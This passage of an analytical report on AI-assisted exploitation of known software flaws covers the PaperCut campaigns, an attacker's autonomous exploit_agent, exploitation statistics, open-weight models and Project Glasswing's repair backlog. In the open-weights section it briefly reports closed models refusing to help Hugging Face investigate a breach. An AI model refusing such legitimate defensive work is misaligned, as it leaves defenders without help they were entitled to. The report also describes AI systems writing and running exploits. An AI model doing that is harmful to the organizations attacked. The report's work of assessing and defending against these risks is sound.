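| Time from fix to the attacks described | About two to six weeks | Four days |
| Victims | No total published | At least 440 servers at 395 organizations |
| Known harm | Data theft and ransomware | Stolen login details; later harm unclear |
| Reported use of AI | None | Writing exploits and running the campaign |

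The two cases suggest that AI shortened the time between a fix and a large campaign. Both involve the same maker and similar customers, which removes some of the differences that usually make such comparisons unreliable. A shorter gap also means that more servers are still vulnerable when the campaign begins. If PaperCut's customers patched as fast as Tallyroom's did in the worked example, with the number of unpatched servers halving every 30 days, 91% would still be vulnerable after four days, compared with 50% after 30 days.

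But two cases cannot prove that AI caused the change. Somebody had working exploits for the 2026 flaws before any patch existed, and news of those attacks may have prompted others to move quickly. Attackers also sometimes moved fast before AI agents existed. In 2014, the first attempt to exploit Heartbleed came less than a day after disclosure. The advisory on the 2023 attacks gives dates for the attacks but not for the preparations, so the attackers may have started building their exploit weeks after the patch and finished in a few hours.

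The speed of the break-ins is weak evidence for an effect of AI. Once an exploit works, an ordinary script can run it against a long list of servers, and the WannaCry attack spread without human help in 2017. The four hours of preparation are better evidence. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that security researchers, including a team at the company Huntress, also used language models to produce working exploits for the 2026 flaws within a day of disclosure, so the attacker's pace was not a fluke. However, nobody timed a skilled person doing the same work without a model.

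The harm is also hard to compare. In 2023 some victims lost data and received ransom demands. In 2026 GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or pass the access on to other criminals. GreyNoise and several incident-response companies worked around the clock to warn the victims, which may have prevented some further harm.

### Attackers' own AI systems

Google's threat researchers reported in November 2026 that they had found an AI system called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. Riley describes it as the first system the researchers had seen attackers use to turn security patches into exploits without human involvement. It also ran the exploits automatically. Two months earlier, the same researchers said they had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets.

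The server held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google did not disclose how many organizations the system had broken into (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). The stolen data show that the operator had some success, but it is unclear how much of it came from AI-written exploits, because the server also held conventional attack tools.

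Other attackers used AI for parts of an intrusion. One used a system called CAIRN during a break-in in the US aerospace industry, and another scanned organizations across Asia for weaknesses between late August and early October. Scanning does no damage by itself, so the second case is evidence of interest more than of harm. Google also found that some AI-written exploits did not work and that these systems leave recognizable traces.

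Criminals have been breaking into companies' cloud accounts to run AI models at the companies' expense. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day, and total charges reached $1 million in the worst cases. An attacker who steals computing power pays none of the exploit costs that researchers have measured.

All of exploit_agent's reported work was on known flaws. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, said that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale." His colleagues think that attackers may find it more efficient to point models at published flaws than to hunt for unknown ones. This supports the concern about Tallyroom, since its users have more to fear from an easily made exploit for a published flaw than from the discovery of an unknown one. Google sells security tools, including AI ones, so it benefits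 when people are alarmed about attacks, but the exposed server is evidence that does not depend on Google's opinion.

Attackers have also used AI on unknown flaws. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit first.

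### The disclosures of October 2026

People called October "Black October" after a burst of critical flaws was disclosed that month. The best known were in GitLab and in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, discusses them in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). The disclosures came as people were finding and reporting steeply rising numbers of flaws, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain.

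These events involve the discovery of flaws, so they should not be counted as attacks on known ones. A flaw that a researcher reports and the maker repairs may never hurt anybody. But each disclosure adds a known vulnerability, with its own patch gap, to the ones owners already have to deal with. If a school has time to install 10 patches a month and 20 come out, it will fall behind even if attackers get no better at writing exploits.

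Lambert also mentions a large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance at the end of the month. He doubts it indicates much, because the industry had suffered big thefts long before AI could have helped.

### What the counts show

The available statistics conflict. According to Google figures reported in Greig (2026), attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by two-thirds, from about 11 to about 18. Google attributes the increase to attackers' quick use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

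Disclosures were rising even faster. Makers and researchers published 5,045 flaws in January and 10,740 in August. With about twice as many new flaws to choose from, attackers might have exploited more of them even if their tools had stayed the same.

In one of Google's examples, a research company's AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust software. One group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days of its disclosure in February, and five more groups did so within a week. The discovery is the only documented use of AI in this case. The attackers may have used AI too, but their speed alone does not prove it.

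The security company VulnCheck found less cause for alarm. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, close to the 196 and 194 it gives for 2024 and 2025. In total, 495 flaws had new evidence of exploitation, up 10% from the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. Of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. VulnCheck concludes that the effect of AI so far was "real but modest". VulnCheck makes its money from data on exploited flaws, so it had no obvious reason to play down the threat.

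Other figures in the same analysis suggest that attackers were getting faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. The share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%, which alone would tend to lengthen the median. So the speed-up seems to have come among flaws that were already public, where a tool that turns patches into exploits would help attackers.

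About 30% of the 495 flaws had been public for more than a year before the first evidence of an attack, and 55 had been public for more than four years. Some of those attacks may have gone unnoticed for years, but others were probably new, so a flaw is not safe just because it has been public for a long time without any attacks.

VulnCheck's figures stop at the end of June, so they cannot show any effect of GLM 5.3, whose weights came out in August, or include the PaperCut campaign. Google's figures run two months longer and count only flaws disclosed in the same period, so the two sets are compatible.

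### Acceleration or disaster?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, several people predicted what would happen if criminals got a model like it. Lambert quotes three of these predictions. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said the model "would be an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote that the fallout from the spread of such capabilities "could be severe". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expected "chaos" from a large supply of exploits for unknown flaws.

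OpenAI's filters restricted what customers could do with GPT-5.5, so its launch provides little evidence about an open model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) discusses the argument of early skeptics, who cited the launch because GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests.

GLM 5.3 was a better test. It arrived about four months after Mythos Preview, at the short end of the lag that AISI had measured, and Fasano and colleagues judged that it significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors. In a post dated October 6, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), Lambert pointed out that the model had been public for over a month without much sign that anything had changed. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if somebody had released Mythos itself in April. He expected more incidents, but "more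 like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

Others thought that open models were the main danger. Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that these models can make several stages of an attack easier and help criminals run long confidence tricks with little supervision. The Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning in June. The agencies expected AI to accelerate threats dramatically within months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Uren (2026) takes the warning to mean that governments no longer believed they could keep these capabilities away from attackers, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The PaperCut campaign began ten weeks after the warning.

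Lambert's view is closer to the official forecast than the tone of the debate suggests, since both include an acceleration. He mainly disagrees with people who expected something worse. He says they in effect predicted that open models would cripple computer infrastructure and do unprecedented harm. This had not happened by the time he wrote, but some of them had claimed less. Anthropic said only that the fallout "could" be severe, and five or six weeks without such an event do not refute that.

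On October 30, after that month's disclosures, Lambert said that he largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and that he was not a security expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what was coming, which he now described as an expensive and forced change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability but not catastrophe.

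He still thought there was a big difference between technology companies working hard to protect their customers and public infrastructure going down. He used Epoch AI's attack on Firefox to argue that an exploit is only one step, because the attacker still has to get people to visit the harmful page. This is right about browsers, but the PaperCut attacker didn't need anyone to visit a page because the servers were already on the internet, as 3,000 of Tallyroom's are.

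Even if Lambert is right, his argument does not support the claim that a capable tool adds little risk to a program with a known flaw. An acceleration of existing kinds of attack still increases the risk. A town's schools could lose their pupils' data in an acceleration that barely affected the country as a whole.

### Why incident counts mislead

Both sides appeal to the number of known incidents, which depends on much more than the number of attacks:

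recorded incidents = attacks × share that somebody detects × share of those that become public

Suppose 1,000 attacks occur in a year, victims or security companies detect 40% of them, and half of those detected become public. The public record then contains 200 incidents. If detection improves to 60% the next year, the record contains 300, a 50% increase, although the number of attacks hasn't changed. If attacks instead rise to 1,500 while the share of detected attacks that become public falls from half to a third, the record still contains 200.

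Exploited flaws became much more common in VulnCheck's data from 2024 onward. VulnCheck thinks this is largely because three security companies began assigning official numbers to WordPress plugin flaws on a large scale. The count also depends on which list is used. VulnCheck's own decoy servers recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, but CISA's official catalogue of exploited flaws included only 12 of those 61.

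Attacks that used AI are even harder to count, because an exploit does not show whether a person or a model wrote it. Google learned about exploit_agent because the operator was careless with a server, and a more careful operator might have gone unnoticed. The known cases may come mostly from attackers who make mistakes, and so may understate both how common such systems are and how well they work. But attackers who let AI run without restrictions leave more traces, so investigators may now notice some intrusions that a patient human would have hidden.

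Some harm also comes late. In 2023, schools received ransom demands more than a month after PaperCut released its patch. In 2026, the attacker had login details from 280 servers. It isn't known what the attacker planned to do with them, and a criminal who buys such details may wait months before using them. Lambert first judged GLM 5.3 after a little more than a month, but in VulnCheck's data the median time before any evidence of an attack on a flaw was 80 days. VulnCheck warns that its most recent numbers will grow as more evidence comes in.

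Finally, nobody can observe what would have happened without the models. If Google did stop a mass attack by finding the zero-day first, no count of victims includes that attack. Predictions of disaster may also have alarmed some owners into patching sooner, which would have prevented some of the predicted harm. Victim counts can also overstate the effect of AI. The PaperCut attacker was already attacking other products in July and, without AI, might have spent the first days of September breaking into something else by older methods. In that case, the effect of AI is the difference between 395 and the number of organizations those methods would have reached.

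A better test would use a control group, as Arora and colleagues did with published and secret flaws. After the release of an open-weight model, researchers could compare attacks on known flaws that the model can exploit in the laboratory with attacks on similar flaws that it cannot. If attacks rose only on the flaws the model can exploit, the model would be the likely cause. The comparison would exaggerate the added harm if attackers had switched from one group to the other, so the researchers would need to count victims across both.

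## Do defenders gain as much from the same tool?

The schools hit by the PaperCut campaign could have used the same DeepSeek model as the attacker, but it would have done little for them unless it helped them patch their servers sooner. The marginal-risk argument depends on defenders gaining enough from a tool to offset what attackers gain. Finding flaws first helps only with unknown flaws. Tallyroom's flaw is already known, so defenders' gains have to come from testing and installing the fix sooner, or from detecting and containing attacks.

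### Does finding flaws make software safer?

More than 20 years ago, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether software gets safer when well-meaning researchers look for its flaws. When a researcher reports a flaw, the maker publishes a patch, which also alerts attackers. Many owners patch slowly, so some of them suffer break-ins. If the researcher keeps quiet, perhaps nobody else ever finds the flaw and no harm follows. But an attacker may find it, exploit it in secret for a while, and then cause the same public wave of attacks once the secret gets out. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected harm only if

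p × (harm from secret attacks + harm from public attacks) > harm from public attacks

where p is the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw independently. Suppose secret attacks would cost victims $200,000 and public ones $800,000. Disclosure is then worthwhile only if p is above 80%.

To estimate p, Rescorla studied flaws found between 1997 and 2002. If researchers were using up the supply of flaws in a program, they should have found fewer as it aged. Evidence of such a decline was very weak. At best, half of a program's flaws would be gone after about two and a half years, and the data were also consistent with no decline at all. If the supply is large, an attacker is unlikely to find the same flaw as a researcher. Even if attackers would eventually find every flaw, later harm counts for a little less than harm today. Rescorla calculated that, with a discount of 3% a year, an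 attacker's discovery would have to be about 12% more harmful than a researcher's to justify disclosure.

Rescorla also noted that faster patching makes disclosure more attractive, while faster development of attacks from patches makes it less attractive. AI could speed up both. If AI-written exploits doubled the public harm in the example to $1.6 million, p would have to exceed 89%. If AI helped owners patch quickly enough to cut the public harm to $200,000, the threshold would be 50%.

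Ozment (2005) challenged this argument in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, noting that Rescorla's database was often vague about when a flaw had entered a program and when somebody had found it. Ozment dated the flaws in one version of the operating system OpenBSD more carefully. Two statistical models fitted the data acceptably, and both indicated that the supply of flaws was shrinking. Ozment did not consider this conclusive, and a later analysis of more data found a slower decline. Still, the results showed that searching for flaws might make a program safer over time.

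### How often two people find the same flaw

Other researchers have measured rediscovery directly. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) is a study by the research organization RAND of a private group's collection of exploits for unknown flaws. It defines the collision rate as the percentage of flaws that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked for duplicate reports among more than 2,600 flaws in browsers, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL.

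| Study | What it counted | Share found more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft bulletins, 2002–2004, that credited more than one finder | Just under 8% |
| RAND, as Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports | Secret flaws that others found | 5.7% within a year |
| Herr and colleagues | Flaws that different people reported | 12.7% overall: 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android |

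In RAND's collection, the rediscovery rate was under 1% for the first 90 days, and the average exploit had a life expectancy of 6.9 years. The collection was small and may have been unusual, according to Lawfare. Herr and colleagues corrected an earlier version of their study, which had counted some automatic duplicates and repeat reports from the same person as rediscoveries. In their revised data, more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

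None of these studies shows how often attackers find the same flaws as defenders, since criminals rarely report what they find. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* gives figures that Katie Moussouris drew from a market model, in which the two sides' discoveries overlapped by 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature products. All these estimates suggest that most flaws a defender finds are not ones an attacker was about to find.

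They also predate capable AI models, which may raise the rates. If attackers and defenders run similar models on the same code, they may well find the same flaws. In September 2026 VulnCheck identified 18 flaws that Anthropic had found but that somebody fixed before Anthropic reported them. The number is small, but most of Anthropic's findings had not yet reached the software's maintainers, and VulnCheck expected more such cases as the findings aged. A defender gains more by finding a flaw first when attackers are more likely to find the same flaw.

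### When both sides search harder

A better search tool helps attackers and defenders find more flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modeled what happens as both invest more. Suppose a program has N flaws, attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each at random. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have missed, so on average they have

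usable flaws = A × (N − D) ÷ N

If a program has ten flaws and each side finds two, they will usually find different ones, and attackers will have an average of 1.6 flaws that defenders missed. If each side finds five, that average rises to 2.5. If each side finds all ten, attackers will have none left to use. More searching therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools could decisively favor defenders in the long run if the tools found most flaws faster than programmers added new ones. They considered the short-term effect ambiguous.

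The model assumes that a flaw is useless to attackers once defenders find it. That is a reasonable simplification for the unknown flaws that Garfinkel and Dafoe were studying, but it is false for Tallyroom, where everyone knows about the flaw and 4,000 firms still have it. One can extend the model by supposing that defenders repair only a share r of the flaws they find before attackers use them:

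usable flaws = A × (1 − r × D ÷ N)

| Flaws each side finds, out of ten | Attackers' usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | If defenders repair 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 7.0 |

If defenders repair less than half of what they find, better search tools keep helping attackers until both sides have found everything. The real result could be worse, because attackers also learn from published fixes about flaws they had missed.

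Murphy and Stone make the related objection that the defenders' eventual advantage depends on their investing in defense, and many companies invest very little. Google used AI to find a flaw in the database program SQLite and fix it before the faulty version came out. Companies at the other extreme tend to spend more only after a break-in. A tool available to both kinds of company would widen the gap between them.

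### Who can use a fix

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), written before AI models could write exploits, explains when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. How much attackers gain depends mainly on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the research but not to make the discovery themselves. Ready-made exploit code widens this zone to include people with very little skill, such as the Tallyroom thief.

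How much defenders gain also depends on whether a fix exists and how hard it is to distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe thought disclosing software flaws often favors defense, because makers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch fully solves the problem, and it can spread automatically. They were less optimistic about AI research, because its misuse often exploits social habits. For example, criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

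An AI model that writes exploits attacks software, which Shevlane and Dafoe contrast with locks. The contrast favors defenders only where patches spread easily. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, one building at a time. The unpatched copies of Tallyroom are closer to those locks than to a website that its owner can fix for everyone at once, because somebody has to update each of the 4,000 servers.

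A capable model could still help defenders. Some firms put off the patch because they fear it will disrupt their accounts, and a model could test it on a copy of their system first. A firm with no technical staff might hire a company that uses AI to look after hundreds of small clients. A model could also watch for signs of an attack and disconnect the server before the thief found the bank details. These uses require someone to set up the tool and pay for it, but they don't require the ability to write exploits. Murphy and Stone cite surveys in which many companies had not installed even standard intrusion-detection software.

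In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier imagines networks in which AI agents find and patch flaws automatically. But software makers now control when patches come out, so license agreements would have to change for that to happen. If defenders can find flaws in old software but can't reliably patch them, he expects attackers to focus there.

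### Project Glasswing and the backlog of repairs

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, is the largest published effort to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Anthropic concluded that progress, once limited by how fast flaws could be found, was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch the flaws AI had found.

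Early numbers support this. By the same date, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97 of them (Openwall, 2026). According to an account on longform.social, some maintainers (the people who look after a project, often unpaid) asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to design patches. They were also dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written reports from other people.

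By November, there were more findings but still few repairs:

| Date in 2026 | Flaws counted | Known to be patched |
|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 1,596 disclosed to open-source projects | 97 (6%) |
| November 9 | 7,349 made public in Anthropic's ledger | 217 (3%) |
| November 30 | 5,087 identified in open-source projects | 629 (12%) |

The second row comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), and the third from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Three weeks of patching is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two counts. The ledger may be slow to record repairs, or the counts may include different things. Either way, people had repaired only a small share of the flaws.

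VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings, but as of September Anthropic had reported less than 10% of its findings to maintainers, so they could not act on most of them. Some findings were wrong or unimportant. The developers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports, and Anthropic marked 1,654 of its findings as duplicates and withdrew another 419. Schneier (2026) wrote in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that there was "something fishy about the data" and criticized the company for withholding details.

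Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 officially numbered flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. This may be because defenders found the others in time or because most of the others were of little use to attackers, but the count alone doesn't show which.

Anthropic had more success with its own systems, where it reports fixing over 18,000 security issues. Many of these may have been minor, so the number is not comparable with the others. But a company that finds a flaw in its own system can also decide to fix it, pay for the work and install the fix. A volunteer maintainer may have no money for the work and can't install the update for users.

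*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) explains the backlog in terms of cost. It divides the work into generating a report, checking it, showing its impact, preparing a fix, and reviewing and shipping that fix. AI has made the first step much cheaper, but someone still has to do the others. In an earlier project with an older model, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports about Firefox, of which 22 turned out to be vulnerabilities. If each report took half an hour to two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking them all would cost $5,600 to $56,000. These figures are illustrative because Mozilla did not publish its costs, but they show that checking can cost as much as running the model or more.

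Pesoli and colleagues want whoever runs the search to pay for checking too, and to send maintainers a tested patch with each report. They would judge such projects by how many fixes are accepted per hour of maintainers' work. OpenAI's system for finding Linux flaws is a step in this direction because it also writes patches. But Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still described repair as the bottleneck in October, when Anthropic folded Glasswing into a broader program with three levels of access.

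Even a successful patch can leave users who update late worse off for a while, since a model may be able to build an exploit from it within hours. In January 2027, Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws. If that means publishing the details after 30 days, it will put pressure on software makers that are slow to fix flaws, but it will also leave their users exposed if no patch is ready.

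### Software that updates itself

Firefox shows how much better defenders can do when they control the whole process. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Mozilla reported 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had identified for Firefox 150, 180 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. In April 2026 it fixed 423 security bugs from all sources. Mozilla could handle the model's findings because it already had systems for testing the browser, removing duplicate reports, checking patches and shipping updates.

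Mozilla has also shortened the patch gap. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports a faster release cycle since September. In the six weeks that Epoch AI studied, Mozilla released a new version about once a week. It also restricts access to its records of fixed security bugs until most users have the update.

Even so, GLM 5.3 built a working attack on each of those versions. A weekly release limits how long an attack stays useful, but it cannot prevent one that takes a day or two to build. To prevent those, Mozilla would have to release fixes faster or hide them better, which is difficult in an open-source project. Still, most Firefox users are safe from a flaw a week or two later without having to know about it, while a Tallyroom owner who does nothing stays vulnerable indefinitely.

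This difference may help explain how defenders can gain overall while some fall behind. Aspen Digital looked for declines in threat, vulnerability and harm across the whole internet, and suggests that defenders "may finally be gaining momentum", especially in software security. Internet-wide measures like these can improve because large companies are writing better software, even if small firms with old servers face more attacks.

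### Open weights as a defense

Some people argue that defenders need open-weight models even though attackers can download them too. With these models, defenders can keep confidential code in-house and do not depend on a developer's permission or prices. Developers' filters can also hinder defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after closed American models refused to help.

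Z.ai made this case when it announced GLM 5.3, saying an open world must also have "an open shield." The company said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high or critical in severity. It offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It also delayed publishing the model's weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime.

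The delay gave those partners a chance to find unknown flaws before attackers had the model. It helped much less with known flaws. If owners patched at the same rate as Tallyroom's owners in the original story, about 87% of the machines vulnerable at the start of a two-week delay would still be vulnerable at the end.

An open-weight model is free to download, but Pesoli and colleagues point out that the user still pays for computing, set-up and checking. A cheaper model that produces more false alarms can cost more overall. Attackers have less checking to do, because they need only one working exploit and can discard the failures, while a defender must make sure that a patch does not break anything.

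An alternative is to give defenders wider access to closed models. Pesoli and colleagues describe OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks users' identities before giving them more capable tools. OpenAI planned to extend it to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams that look after critical software. Tallyroom's maker might qualify for such a program and find the next flaw before a thief did. But most of the firms that have not patched the current flaw would have no reason to apply and nobody on staff to use the model.
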